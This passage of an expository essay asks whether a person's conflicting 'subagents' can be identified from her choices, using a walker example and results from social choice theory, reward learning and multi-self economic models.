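The weights are unique, apart from a common factor, if each person has a pair of lotteries between which everyone else is indifferent and that person is not. The walker's two selves meet this condition. Her comfort-seeker is indifferent between a walk and a gamble with a 5/7 chance of the phone and a 2/7 chance of studying, since both are worth 5 to it. To her planner, the walk is worth 5 and the gamble only about 1.7. Her planner is indifferent between the walk and a gamble with a 5/6 chance of studying and a 1/6 chance of the phone, but her comfort-seeker is not. So if we knew both selves' rewards and could watch the walker choose among gambles, we could calculate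 the planner's weight exactly instead of confining it to a range.

But this requires fixing the units first. In 1986 Amartya Sen objected that nobody can determine Harsanyi's weights independently of the utility functions they multiply. D'Aspremont and Mongin's *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (2008) lists this among Sen's main objections to reading the theorem as a case for utilitarianism. Choices among lotteries leave the unit of a person's utility arbitrary, so one can halve the utilities and double the weight. Fleurbaey and colleagues explain that weighted utilitarianism needs weights that stay the same whatever the utility functions turn out to be, but Harsanyi's weights change with the units. Greaves's *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* even states the theorem with an unweighted sum, which is correct as long as one picks suitable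 scales for the utilities.

An earlier objection by Sen goes further, because it changes the rule as well as the units. A person's well-being might be measured by the cube of their von Neumann–Morgenstern utility. Society would then rank outcomes by a weighted sum of the cube roots of well-being, even though nobody, including society, ranked any lottery differently. For the walker, cubing gives the planner (216, 125, 0) and the comfort-seeker (0, 125, 343), and adding up the cube roots gives the old totals of 6, 10 and 7. Both selves keep their rankings, but the strength of their preferences changes. The planner's preference for studying over walking was a fifth as strong as its preference for walking over the phone, and is now almost three-quarters as strong.

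John Weymark formalized Sen's arguments in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism* (1991). In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005), he granted that John Broome and Mathias Risse had pointed to a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored. But he didn't think their proposal met Sen's objection. Greaves is more sympathetic to Harsanyi. She argues that before decision theory existed, the word "well-being" didn't refer to any one of these scales, so Harsanyi was free to settle the matter by adopting von Neumann and Morgenstern's. On this view, the dispute about cubes is "a semantic storm in a teacup". She sets aside the separate problem of comparing one person's units with another's.

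Her reply is less useful for subagents. Harsanyi could imagine offering lotteries to each person separately to find each one's utility function. Nobody can offer a gamble to the comfort-seeker alone. Every gamble goes to the walker, and her choices already reflect the arbitration rule. An observer who says that the planner has "more weight" than the comfort-seeker must therefore explain what unit is used to compare their utilities, and can't get that unit from the walker's choices.

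### Four models of the same choices

The cube-root rule is still a kind of sum. Quite different rules can also produce the walker's behavior. She takes the walk whenever she can and otherwise picks the phone over studying. Here are four models of this:

- **Model A** adds the rewards with equal weights. The planner has (6, 5, 0) and the comfort-seeker has (0, 5, 7).
- **Model B** gives the choice to the subagent with the largest stake. The planner still has (6, 5, 0), but the comfort-seeker has (0, 7, 6.5).
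- **Model C** lets the planner dominate. The planner has (0, 6, 5), and the comfort-seeker can have any reward.
- **Model D** takes a majority vote on each pair of options. The planner and comfort-seeker have the same rankings as in A, and a third self ranks the walk first, then the phone, then studying.

The table shows how each model arrives at the four choices.

| Model | All three options | Study or walk | Walk or phone | Study or phone |
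|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Totals 6, 10, 7: **walk** | 6 against 10: **walk** | 10 against 7: **walk** | 6 against 7: **phone** |
| B | Comfort-seeker outbids planner, 7 to 6: **walk** | Comfort-seeker, 7 to 1: **walk** | Planner, 5 to 0.5: **walk** | Comfort-seeker, 6.5 to 6: **phone** |
| C | Planner's favorite: **walk** | Planner's favorite: **walk** | Planner's favorite: **walk** | Planner's favorite: **phone** |
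| D | Walk beats each of the others: **walk** | Two votes to one: **walk** | Two votes to one: **walk** | Two votes to one: **phone** |

All four models produce the same behavior for the walker, but they give her selves different goals. The comfort-seeker prefers the phone to the walk in A and has the opposite preference in B. The planner likes studying best in A and least in C. The comfort-seeker never gets to decide in C, so it could have any preferences there. D also includes a self that the other three models lack.

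Anyone who keeps the planner's reward and switches to the auction must reverse the comfort-seeker's preference, as B does, whatever numbers they choose for the comfort-seeker. The winner of an auction always gets its favorite, and the planner's favorite is studying. For the walk to be chosen from the full menu, the comfort-seeker must therefore win and must like the walk best. It must also win the choice between studying and the phone, where the planner bids 6. With studying at 0, the phone must be worth more than 6 to the comfort-seeker, and the walk must be worth more than the phone.

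Switching from the auction to the sum requires no change to the goals. If the modeler adds up B's rewards, the totals are 6, 12 and 6.5, and the walker makes the same four choices as before. Every comfort-seeker that works in the auction also works in the sum, because a comfort-seeker that likes the walk best doesn't need a compromise to get it. The sum also works with comfort-seekers that like the phone best.

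These conditions also show which claims hold under both rules. If the planner has (6, 5, 0), then the comfort-seeker prefers the phone to studying under either the sum or the auction, so an observer can conclude this without knowing which of the two rules the walker uses. The observer would need to know the rule to work out how the comfort-seeker values the walk.

### How to find a compensation

The same method works for any rule:

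1. Write down the behavior, as a choice from every menu or an action in every state, and hold it fixed.
2. Choose a rule and its settings.
3. Turn each observed choice into a condition on the rewards, and search for rewards that meet all the conditions.
4. Report the rewards that do, including how much they differ from one another. If there are none, report that the rule can't produce this behavior.

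The difficulty of step 3 depends on the rule. Under a sum, each option the agent passes over gives one simple inequality, and standard software can solve these inequalities even when there are many options. Under dominance with no ties, the modeler can read the first subagent's ranking directly from the choices. The auction takes more work because either subagent might win each menu. With two subagents and four menus, there are 16 ways to assign the winners, and the modeler has to check which are possible.

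The search can fail. Suppose a different person, call her the scroller, behaves like the walker except that she picks the phone when all three options are available. The sum can't account for this, since her choice from the full menu requires the phone to have a higher total than the walk, and her choice from the pair requires a lower one. Dominance fails for the same reason. Majority voting fails too, because the walk wins both of its pairwise votes and so would also win on the full menu. The auction succeeds, using the rewards from Model A. (How much behavior each rule can fit in general is a matter for theorems.)

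Skalse and Abate describe the same search from the point of view of an algorithm that has the wrong model of behavior. Suppose the true reward is $R^*$ and the person turns rewards into behavior by a process $g$, while the algorithm assumes a different process $f$. With enough data, the algorithm arrives at some reward $R_H$ that satisfies

$$f(R_H) = g(R^*)$$

If $g$ is the sum, $f$ is the auction and $R^*$ is the pair of rewards in Model A, then $R_H$ could be the pair in Model B. The algorithm would fit the walker's choices perfectly, so no prediction error would reveal that it was wrong about her comfort-seeker. Skalse and Abate count the mistake about $f$ as harmless only if any $R_H$ satisfying the equation is equivalent to $R^*$ in whatever respect matters, and $f$ can produce every behavior that $g$ can. When $f$ can't, the algorithm may find no $R_H$ that satisfies the equation,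 but the modeler at least learns that something is wrong.

### What each setting can absorb

Often a modeler keeps the rule and adjusts only one of its settings. How much this can hide depends on the setting.

Adjusting the *weights* can offset changes in the strength of a subagent's preferences. If all its rewards are multiplied by a positive number, dividing its weight by that number cancels the change. Because choices depend only on which total is highest, weights can also offset some changes that aren't uniform. Suppose the comfort-seeker values the phone at 12 instead of 7. With equal weights, the totals for studying, walking and the phone are 6, 10 and 12, so the walker would pick the phone. If the planner has 60% of the weight, the totals are 3.6, 5 and 4.8, and she walks again. Some set of weights keeps her walking for any positive phone value below 30. At 30, the planner needs more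 than 5/6 of the weight to keep the walk ahead of the phone, but then she would choose studying. Weights also can't offset a complete reversal of a subagent's preferences unless the modeler allows them to be negative.

When the modeler changes which subagent has which goals, changing the *priority order* can keep behavior the same. In Model C, the modeler can put the comfort-seeker first, give it the planner's reward of (0, 6, 5), and give the planner any goals at all. But no order works with the rewards in Model A, because under dominance they never lead to a walk from the full menu. The first subagent must have the ranking that her choices reveal, and if that ranking has no ties, the subagents below it can have any goals.

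A *switching boundary* determines which menus constrain each subagent's preferences. Model B has an equivalent without bids, in which the planner decides between the walk and the phone, and the comfort-seeker decides on the other three menus. The planner then only has to prefer the walk to the phone, so studying could be its favorite or least favorite option. If the modeler also gives the walk-or-phone menu to the comfort-seeker, the choices stay the same and the planner's preferences are unconstrained. In general, moving the boundary frees a subagent from the constraints of every menu it gives up and constrains whichever subagent takes the menu over. No boundary works for the selves in Model A, because one of them would have to choose the walk from the full menu and neither likes it best.

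If the modeler can add subagents freely, new ones can offset nearly any other change to the model. In a sum, adding $h$ to the planner's reward doesn't change behavior if a new subagent has the reward $-h$, and the comfort-seeker's reward can stay the same. The third voter in Model D does something similar. The planner and comfort-seeker have opposite rankings, so their votes always cancel out and the third self decides everything. Any other pair with exactly opposite rankings would produce the same behavior. Model D is therefore rather weak evidence for a conflict between planning and comfort, since that conflict never affects what she does.

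Adding subagents can't always offset a change in the rule. Under dominance, a new subagent at the bottom of the order affects behavior only when all those above it are indifferent, so it can't compensate for a change in the ranking at the top.

### Actions that follow one another

When one action leads to another, a modeler can always find a compensation under any of these four rules. The reward in Armstrong and Mindermann's greedy pair, $R_\pi$, gives 1 for each action of the observed policy $\pi$ and 0 for everything else. It also works for an agent that looks ahead, because following $\pi$ earns the maximum of 1 at every step, and departing from it loses at least 1 that the agent can't make up later.

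Suppose several subagents each correctly forecast what the whole agent will do. Under an equal-weight sum, the planner can have any reward $T$, and the comfort-seeker then has reward $R_\pi - T$. Under dominance, the first subagent has reward $R_\pi$, and the others can have any reward. If three subagents vote, two of them have reward $R_\pi$.

The auction requires larger rewards, because the subagent that wants the observed behavior has to outbid the others in every state. If the others' rewards always lie between −1 and 1 and each later step counts for 90% of the one before, the gap between the best and worst totals any of them can get is at most 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20. A reward of 21 for each observed action is therefore enough to win every time. In each case, at least one subagent can have any goals in every state (within those reward limits, for the auction) without changing the behavior.

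Less peculiar rewards can also keep behavior the same. The walker sets out for the café and ends up on her phone. One explanation was that each of her selves expected to be in charge when she arrived. Another is that both selves forecast correctly and the comfort-seeker enjoys the trip, which is worth 4 to it. Going to the café and looking at the phone is then worth 4 + 7 = 11 in total, which is more than the 10 for a walk. A modeler can thus compensate for a change in what the selves believe by changing what they want. Telling her what will happen at the café may therefore not change her behavior, because she may already know and like going there.

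Each subagent's reward is also ambiguous on its own, even with the rule held fixed and the other subagents left alone. Suppose the planner gets an extra 3 for going to the café and loses 3 for whatever it does there. Its total for every sequence of actions is the same as before, so it behaves identically, but it now seems to like the trip and dislike the destination. The general form of this change assigns a number $\Phi(s)$ to each state and adds

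$$\gamma\, \mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')] - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for each action in state $s$, where $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ is the discount, as before. As *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains, Magnac and Thesmar proved in 2002 that this is essentially the only ambiguity for a single agent in a standard econometric model, provided that the observer knows the environment and the discount. In that model the agent chooses better actions more often but not always, so its choice probabilities reveal how much better they are as well as which is best.

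With several subagents, the same change lowers all of a subagent's Q-values in a state by an equal amount, $\Phi(s)$. It therefore doesn't alter the order of the actions' summed Q-values, the stakes in an auction or the dominant subagent's ranking of actions. A modeler can apply it to every subagent, with a different $\Phi$ for each, and combine it with any of the compensations above.

Letting the rewards change over time makes the ambiguity worse, since a new one can appear at every time step, as *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Sparsity and Rank Priors* (2025) points out. If the walker studies in the morning and scrolls at night, the planner's weight may fall during the day, or the planner may keep the same weight but care less about the exam by evening. In a weighted sum, both explanations produce the same behavior.

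### Are these rewards contrived?

A reward of 1 for whatever somebody happens to do just copies their behavior, and a comfort-seeker defined as "the observed policy minus the planner" isn't a real part of anybody. If all compensations looked like this, we could dismiss them by requiring sensible goals, and the trade-off wouldn't matter much.

Models A to D don't use such rewards. A and B are the most troublesome pair because they have the same planner, and their comfort-seekers differ only in whether they prefer a walk to a phone. Plenty of people hold each preference. C and D are easier to criticize. Each has one subagent whose ranking is the order revealed by the walker's choices, and one may well doubt that a self that likes studying least should be called a "planner". That objection may be a good reason to reject C, but it comes from our ideas about planners rather than from watching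 her choose.

Economists have also found cases of compensation between models that they had proposed as serious accounts of temptation. Suppose that the evening before, the walker decides which options to leave open, for instance by asking her flatmate to hide the phone. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer proposed that such a person has a *commitment* utility $u$, which reflects what she wants for herself in advance, and a *temptation* utility $v$. She expects to choose whatever has the highest $u + v$, and to suffer from resisting whatever tempts her most. A menu is therefore worth

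$$\max(u + v) - \max v$$

where each maximum is over the options on the menu. Let $u$ be the planner's reward in Model A, (6, 5, 0), and let $v$ be the comfort-seeker's, (0, 5, 7). The full menu is worth 10 − 7 = 3. She expects to take the walk, which is worth 5 in advance, and to lose 2 to the strain of leaving the phone alone. With the phone hidden, the menu is worth 10 − 5 = 5, so hiding it is worth 2 to her.

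Dekel and Lipman (2012), in *Costly Self-Control and Random Self-Indulgence*, compare this with a model in which the walker cannot resist temptation. The tempted self always chooses, but she doesn't know in advance how strong the temptation will be. The tempted self maximizes $v + Au$, where $A$ is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. It values studying at $6A$, walking at $5 + 5A$, and the phone at 7, so it picks the phone if $A$ is below 0.4 and the walk otherwise. In advance, the walker values the phone at 0 and the walk at 5. With a 40% chance of the phone and a 60% chance of the walk, her expected value is 3, as before. If she hides the phone, she is certain to walk, which is worth 5, so hiding it is again worth 2.

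Dekel and Lipman prove that the two models agree in this way about every menu. Changing the tempted self's goals from $v$ to $v + Au$ exactly compensates for changing the rule from a costly compromise to a takeover. The tempted self now shares some of the walker's long-term goals, to an extent that varies from day to day.

Bénabou and Pycia (2002), in *Dynamic inconsistency and self-control*, get the same result from a contest for control. The Doer's goal is $v$ and the Planner's is $u + v$. Each spends effort to win control, and its chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. The Doer gains 7 − 5 = 2 if she picks the phone, and the Planner gains 10 − 7 = 3 if she walks. In equilibrium, their chances of winning are proportional to these gains, 40% and 60%, so the full menu is again worth 3.

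All three models predict that she will ask her flatmate to hide the phone and that she would give up the same amount to have it done, but her reason differs between them. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, she would have gone for the walk anyway and wants to avoid the struggle. In the other two, she is afraid that she won't go. Watching what she does when nobody hides the phone would help distinguish these explanations, and Dekel and Lipman show that combining choices *of* menus with choices *from* menus can separate the compromise from the takeover.

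They also show that the same evidence can narrow down the possible models more under one rule than under another. If we assume random takeovers, her choices of menus fit at most one model. If we assume costly compromises and random temptation, any choices that fit one such model fit infinitely many.

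## How much behavior a fixed rule can be made to fit

Rules differ in how much behavior they can fit. The auction can reproduce the choices of the scroller, who takes the phone from the full menu but chooses the walk when the only other option is the phone. A sum, a priority order or a majority vote can't. With three options, an agent has two possible choices from each of the three pairs and three from the full menu, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 choice functions. Six of them fit a single ordering of the options, and a sum or a strict priority order can produce only those six, however many subagents the modeler adds. Other rules can produce more, and some can produce all 24.

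If a rule can fit every possible behavior by using a suitable set of subagents for each, then no behavior counts as evidence against the rule. A rule that avoids this problem may still fit the same behavior with many different sets, in which case the behavior doesn't determine what the subagents want. For example, the sum rules out 18 of the 24 choice functions, so it is easy to refute, but none of the other six constrains the planner's reward.

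### Putting one subagent in charge of each menu

*Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales* (Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler, 2002) studies the loosest form of context switching, in which any subagent can be in charge of any menu. Each subagent has a strict ranking of the N options. A set of subagents fits a person's choices if the option the person takes from each menu is some subagent's favorite among those available. N subagents are always enough, because the modeler can give each option a subagent that ranks it first and, after each choice, say that the chosen option's subagent was in charge.

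Their Proposition 1 shows that N − 1 subagents are enough when there are N options. The construction starts with any option *b* that the person does not take from the full menu. Each of the other options gets a subagent that ranks it first and *b* second. If she takes something other than *b* from a menu, the subagent that ranks that option first accounts for the choice. If she takes *b*, the menu must be missing at least one option, and the subagent that ranks a missing option first prefers *b* to everything else on the menu.

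For the scroller, let *b* be the walk. Then one subagent ranks the phone first, the walk second and studying last, and the other has the reverse ranking. These are also the rankings of the comfort-seeker and the planner in Model A. The first subagent chooses from every menu except the one with only the walk and the phone, where the second chooses.

Other pairs also fit the scroller's behavior. Three options have six possible rankings, which make 15 different pairs, and five of those fit. In all five, one subagent likes the phone best and the other prefers the walk to the phone. But that other subagent may rank studying first, second or last. Even an observer who knew that she had exactly two subagents and switched between them couldn't tell whether one of them would rather be studying.

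Proposition 2 states that, as the number of options N grows, the proportion of choice functions that switching can fit with fewer than the N − 1 subagents allowed by Proposition 1 tends to 0. In the first step of the proof, the modeler gives all the subagents different favorites. If two of them share a favorite, the modeler can move it to the bottom of one ranking and still explain the same choices, since the other subagent accounts for every choice of that option.

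If N − 2 subagents were enough, at least two options would be nobody's favorite. We can label these *a* and *b* so that one group, at most half of the subagents, prefers *a* to *b* and the rest prefer *b* to *a*. Nobody would then pick *a* from a menu that contains *a*, *b* and all of the first group's favorites, because that group's members would pick their favorites and everyone else prefers *b*. With 20 options there are at least 512 such menus, and a choice function drawn at random will almost certainly pick *a* from at least one of them. Even after allowing for every possible *a*, *b* and group, the bound in the proof shows that 18 subagents can explain less than 0.2% of choice functions for N = 20. For nearly all the rest, the modeler needs 19 subagents to explain choices among 20 options, so the model explains very little.

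### Motives that behavior hides

In some of Kalai and colleagues' examples, the smallest number of orderings matches the number of motives a person has, but in others it doesn't.

They describe a person who tries to be as moral as possible, unless that would be too bad for her, in which case she does whatever is best for herself. Formally, she takes the option with the highest $u$ unless its value on a second scale, $v$, fails to clear a threshold, in which case she takes the option with the highest $v$. The scroller fits this description if $u$ is the planner's reward in Model A, $v$ is the comfort-seeker's and the threshold is 3. On the full menu, the planner's favorite is studying, which is worth 0 to the comfort-seeker, so she picks up her phone. When the only options are the walk and the phone, the planner's favorite is the walk, which is worth 5 to the comfort-seeker, so she walks.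 Her choices violate IIA, and a model that switches between orderings needs two of them to fit her choices.

A variant of this procedure applies the threshold to $u$ instead. Suppose another person has the same two selves and follows the planner whenever its favorite option is worth more than 5.5 *to the planner*, and the comfort-seeker otherwise. Only studying meets that condition, so she studies whenever she can and otherwise prefers the phone to the walk. A single ordering (study, phone, walk) explains all her choices. In general, the options above the threshold come first, in order of $u$, and the others follow in order of $v$. She could feel the same inner conflict every evening, but her choices would not reveal it.

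The count can also be too high. Kalai and colleagues cite the economist Daniel McFadden's observation that people tend to order the second-cheapest wine on the list. If four wines are numbered from 1, the cheapest, to 4, it takes two orderings to fit someone who does this consistently. The first is 2, 1, 4, 3, and it applies when the list includes both or neither of the two cheapest wines. The second is 3, 4, 1, 2, and it applies when the list includes exactly one of them. Doubling the number of wines requires one more subagent. The existing subagents rank the cheaper half above the more expensive half, and the new one does the reverse.

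The minimum number of subagents for N options is log₂ N, rounded up (Proposition 3), so a cellar of 1,000 wines needs 10. Fewer are not enough because each other wine must have a different group of subagents who prefer it to the most expensive one, and no group can include every subagent. With *n* subagents there are only 2ⁿ − 1 such groups, which limits the number of wines.

Nobody has a subagent that ranks wines 2, 1, 4, 3. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the drinker may believe the cheapest bottle is undrinkable, and they accept that this explanation fits the anecdote far better than a minimal set of orderings. But it depends on knowing something about wine, and their method uses only the choices.

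### Two subagents or 281

The paper's last example shows how large the trade-off between the rule and the subagents can be. A voter places N candidates on a line from left to right and picks the middle one from any list with an odd number of names. By Proposition 4, switching needs more than N − 6√N orderings to fit these choices, and at most N − √N + 1. With 400 candidates, it needs more than 280 and at most 381.

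The upper limit comes from a construction like the earlier one. The 19 leftmost candidates get no subagent of their own. Each of the other 381 gets a subagent that ranks it first, and the modeler distributes the second places so that each of the 19 gets at least 20. One of the 19 can be in the middle of a list only if the list contains at most 18 of the other 381. The favorite of at least one of the 20 subagents that rank this candidate second is therefore not on the list, and that subagent can account for the choice.

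Kalai and colleagues doubt that this is the right way to describe the voter. They suggest that "two fixed, diametrically opposed rationales" may explain the choice of the median better, with the voter trying to balance them each time. They leave open how the balancing works, but a simple rule would produce the median. One subagent prefers candidates further to the left, the other prefers candidates further to the right, and they take turns striking out the name they like least until one is left. If the list has an odd number of names, each subagent strikes out the same number, and the middle name remains.

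The voter's behavior can thus be modeled with either two subagents that compromise or at least 281 that take turns. Both models make the same predictions for every list the voter will ever see, but they attribute very different values to the voter. In the first, the voter holds two opposed political convictions. In the second, the voter has no conviction about left and right, and each subagent is devoted to a different candidate. Changing the rule from compromise to turn-taking therefore requires at least 279 more subagents to fit the same behavior.

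### Rules that give every subagent a say

A switching rule lets the modeler put any subagent in charge of any choice, so it ought to fit any behavior. Green and Hojman (2015), in *Monotonic Aggregation of Preferences and the Rationalization of Choice Functions*, reached a similar conclusion for rules that resemble voting, in which every subagent influences every choice. They describe a person by a distribution λ, which assigns a weight to each possible ranking of the options. The rule turns λ into a choice from each menu.

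They call a rule *monotonic* if it meets three conditions. The first is monotonicity: if the rule picks an option, it must still pick that option after some weight moves from one ranking to another that places the option higher and keeps the others in the same order. The second is neutrality: relabeling the options must relabel the choices and have no other effect. The third is continuity: small changes in the weights must not make the choice jump, except by breaking a tie.

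For an option $a$ on a menu $A$, let $Q^r_{aA}(\lambda)$ be the total weight of the rankings that put $a$ in $r$th place or better among the options on that menu. Theorem 1 states that a rule meets the three conditions if and only if there is, for each menu $A$, an increasing function $H_A$ such that the rule always does the following:

$$\text{choose the option } a \text{ with the largest } \; H_A\left(Q^1_{aA}(\lambda), \dots, Q^{|A|-1}_{aA}(\lambda)\right)$$

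Plurality voting, which counts only first places, sets $H_A$ equal to $Q^1_{aA}$. The Borda count adds up all the $Q$s. The function $H_A$ may differ from menu to menu.

Theorem 1 is slightly too strong. Green and Hojman take neutrality to imply that a rule can consider only how often each option comes first, second and so on, but it doesn't. One counterexample, which meets all three conditions, is the rule that picks the option whose worst result in a pairwise vote is the least bad. If four subagents with equal weight have the rankings SWP, SWP, WPS and PSW, where S is studying, W is the walk and P is the phone, the rule picks studying. If the rankings are SWP, SPW, PWS and WSP instead, each option comes first, second and third exactly as often as before, but studying now ties with the walk. It is safer to read what follows as applying to rules that score options by their places in the rankings.

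Theorem 2 states that, for almost every monotonic rule, every choice function results from some distribution λ. ("Almost every" is a technical term here that extends the idea of "with probability one" to an infinite-dimensional space of rules.) A modeler who excludes no rankings in advance can therefore fit any behavior with such a rule.

Under plurality rule, a modeler can reproduce the scroller's choices by giving 40% of the weight to the ranking phone, walk, study, 30% to walk, phone, study, and 30% to study, walk, phone. The phone wins the full menu with 40% of the first places. In pairwise votes, the walk beats the phone by 60 to 40 and studying by 70 to 30, and the phone beats studying by 70 to 30. If the modeler instead gives 40% to study, walk, phone and 30% each to walk, phone, study and phone, walk, study, the person studies when all three options are available, but never when studying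 is one of only two. Studying wins the full menu because the walk and the phone split the other 60% of the first places, as similar candidates can split the vote in an election.

The general proof starts with a person who gives every possible ranking the same weight. All the options then tie on every menu, by neutrality. The modeler shifts the weights slightly to break each tie in favor of whatever the real person chose. With three options, there are five score gaps to control, one for each pair and two for the full menu. The six weights must add up to 1, so five are free. With more options, there are more free weights than gaps. For *n* options, there are (n − 2)2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1 gaps and n! − 1 free weights, so five options give 49 gaps and 119 free weights.

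Besides having enough weights, the modeler must be able to move every gap independently of the others. Most of the proof goes into showing that this is possible for almost every rule. The Borda count is an exception because an option's Borda score on a large menu depends entirely on its results in pairwise votes against each of the others, so fixing the pairwise results restricts what can happen on the full menu. An option that loses both of its pairwise votes can never win from all three, so the Borda count cannot produce a person who studies only when all three options are available.

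The proof also shows that, for any rule covered by Theorem 2, a whole region of distributions fits each choice function. The chosen option wins each menu by some margin, so a small enough change to the weights leaves every choice the same. The scroller would make the same choices with shares of 40, 30 and 30, with shares of 44, 28 and 28, or with a little weight on the three rankings she doesn't yet have.

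Green and Hojman acknowledge that choices alone can't refute such a model. They suggest that this may be a strength, because experiments with three options have found every possible pattern: consistent choices, cycles, people who choose the runner-up from the full menu, and (less often) people who choose the pairwise loser. This is a fair defense of using the model to describe people, but it doesn't help someone who wants to infer goals with it, because the model would have fitted any other results equally well.

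A fixed rule can fit less behavior when the number of subagents is limited. Green and Hojman prove that if only two rankings have weight and there are three options, a monotonic rule can produce only consistent choices or a *compromise effect*, in which the person chooses from the full menu the option that came second in pairwise choices. In their example, a person dividing a dollar with someone else keeps the whole dollar rather than give away a quarter or a half, and gives a quarter rather than a half. When offered all three divisions, she gives a quarter.

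The scroller shows the same pattern, so the phone could be her compromise. Suppose the ranking walk, phone, study has 60% of the weight and the ranking study, phone, walk has 40%, and the rule gives 1 point for first place and 0.8 for second on the full menu. The phone wins with 0.8 points against 0.6 for the walk and 0.4 for studying, while the heavier ranking decides every choice between two options. No part of her likes the phone best in this model, whereas one part does in all five pairs of rankings that fit her by switching. *Reason-based choice*, by de Clippel and Eliaz, also derives the compromise effect from selves with different preferences, but there the selves bargain.

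The table shows how many of the 24 choice functions over three options each rule can produce.

| Rule | Number of subagents | Choice functions out of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, or dominance without a tolerance | Any | 6 |
| Any monotonic rule | Two rankings | At most 12 |
| Borda count | Any | 18 |
| Plurality | Any | 24 |
| Switching | Two | 24 |

### Rules that use the strength of preferences

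The rules in Green and Hojman's theorems use only rankings. Many models in economics, psychology and marketing instead combine the subagents' utilities, in a way that can depend on the menu. Ambrus and Rozen (2015) studied a broad class of these models in *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models*. They found that without a limit on the number of selves, there is typically no behavior that could contradict the model, even if the researcher knows exactly how the utilities combine.

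The word "typically" matters, since a plain weighted sum is a fully specified rule and the scroller refutes it, however many subagents it has.

Ambrus and Rozen reach their result by relating the number of selves to the number of times a person violates IIA, which they propose as a measure of irrationality. In the first version, *Revealed Conflicting Preferences* (2008), they state that the number of selves a rule in their class needs is at most a linear function of the number of violations. A later working paper, *Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models* (2008, revised 2012), adds that if the rule is also scale-invariant (roughly, if the units of utility make no difference), generically at most five "reasons" are needed for every "mistake".

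Five subagents is a ceiling, and actual cases may need far fewer. The scroller violates IIA once, and the auction fitted her choices with two subagents. But the ceiling rises with the number of violations. Ten options make 1,013 menus of at least two options, so an erratic person could violate IIA hundreds of times. The ceiling would then be well over a thousand subagents, although switching never needs more than nine for ten options.

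Ambrus and Rozen conclude that researchers need reliable information about the number of selves. Their results cover groups as well as individuals, and for a household, researchers can simply count the members. For a single person, the number of selves would have to come from evidence other than the person's choices, and it isn't obvious what that evidence would be.

### Rules that stay refutable

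An unlimited supply of subagents doesn't always let a rule fit every pattern of behavior. Giarlotta, Petralia and Watson (2022), in *Bounded rationality is rare*, examined thirteen models of choice, including ones in which a person applies several criteria in a fixed order, overlooks some of the options, or favors the status quo. For each model, the share of choice functions it can explain tends to zero as the number of options grows. This holds even for the model that allows any number of criteria. Each criterion eliminates options before the next one applies, and the order is the same on every menu, so even a long list can't produce arbitrary changes in choice from one menu to another.

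All thirteen models are *hereditary*, which means that if one of them fits a person's choices among all the options, it also fits her choices among any subset of them. So if a hereditary model can't explain some pattern of choices over, say, four options, it can't explain anyone who shows that pattern on any four options. If we divide a large set of options into separate groups of four, a random choice function has an independent chance of showing such a pattern in each group, and with enough groups it is nearly certain to show one.

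The share of choice functions that a single ordering explains falls quickly as options are added, from 25% with three options to 0.12% with four and about 4 in 10 billion with five. The same theorem applies to switching among a fixed number of subagents, because rankings that fit the choices over all the options also fit the choices over any subset. It doesn't apply when the modeler can keep adding subagents, since any behavior then fits the model.

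A rule can also be strict enough to leave only one possible set of goals. *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking (2026)* gives an example that models the probabilities of a person's choices with two systems. One system always picks the best option according to a ranking. The other picks at random, with probabilities proportional to a weight for each option. A third parameter measures the relative importance of the two systems. Proposition 2.1 states that at most one combination of ranking, weights and relative importance fits the probabilities. Under plurality, by contrast, every behavior fits and no fit is unique. But the proposition takes the rule as given, so it doesn't show that a different rule, with different goals, would fit the same probabilities any worse.

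### Whether fewer subagents means a simpler model

Kalai and colleagues propose the number of subagents as a measure of how meaningful an explanation is, though they admit it is crude. Fewer seems better if adding subagents lets a rule fit any behavior, but the count can also make simple behavior look complicated. In one of their own examples, a recruiting officer has one ranking of job candidates and always hires the best candidate from whichever field has the most applicants. Under switching, the model has one subagent for each field, although most people would say that the officer has one standard and a simple habit.

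The number of subagents needed to fit a behavior also depends on the rule. *Rationalization of indecisive choice behavior by majoritarian ballots* gives an example of a person who can find several options on a menu acceptable. Say she would accept any of six dishes, except that she turns down the soup when at least three other dishes are available. If she accepts whatever more than half of her subagents endorse, five subagents are enough. Each is paired with a different one of the other five dishes and objects to the soup only when that dish is on the menu. With two other dishes available, three of the five subagents still endorse the soup, and with three available, only two do. If she accepts whatever *at least one* subagent endorses, she needs at least ten. The paper also proves that both thresholds can fit exactly the same behaviors, those that satisfy IIA. Her choices therefore can't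 reveal which threshold she uses, and whether the model gives her five subagents or ten depends on the threshold the modeler picked.

Counting subagents also leaves out the complexity of the rule. Five options allow 309,586,821,120 choice functions, and by Proposition 1, four subagents are enough for each of them. But there are only 120⁴ = 207,360,000 ways to give four subagents rankings of five options, so each list of rankings has to account for about 1,500 different choice functions on average. Functions that share a list differ in the table that assigns a subagent to each menu, and the number of subagents doesn't reflect the complexity of that table.

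Some people's choices can be explained by a short rule for switching between preference orderings. Kalai and colleagues discuss a diner, originally from Luce and Raiffa, who prefers chicken to steak but orders the steak if the menu also includes frog's legs, perhaps because a kitchen that serves frog's legs can probably cook a steak. Two orderings explain the diner's choices, and the rule for when each applies takes one sentence to state. Kalai and colleagues attribute part of this explanation's appeal to that rule, and call for research on "structured" forms of switching. A different person could also need only two orderings but switch between them in a pattern that takes pages to write down, so the number of orderings doesn't measure how complicated the switching is.

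An explanation that needs only one ordering can still be doubtful. Kalai and colleagues say they would be skeptical of a single ordering if, given what they knew about the options, it implied that the person was minimizing her own well-being. The anti-greedy pair is similar, because in it the walker hates everything she does.

A fairer measure would add the length of the rule to the length of the subagents' goals. The median voter model would then consist of two opposed rankings and a short procedure for striking out names, which seems simpler than 281 partisans and a table of who decides when. But Armstrong and Mindermann used total length, and by that measure the degenerate pairs are about as simple as any model can be. We can use total length to detect a model whose complexity is hidden in the rule, but not to determine which of several short models describes the person.

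## Restrictions and observations that can tell one rule from another

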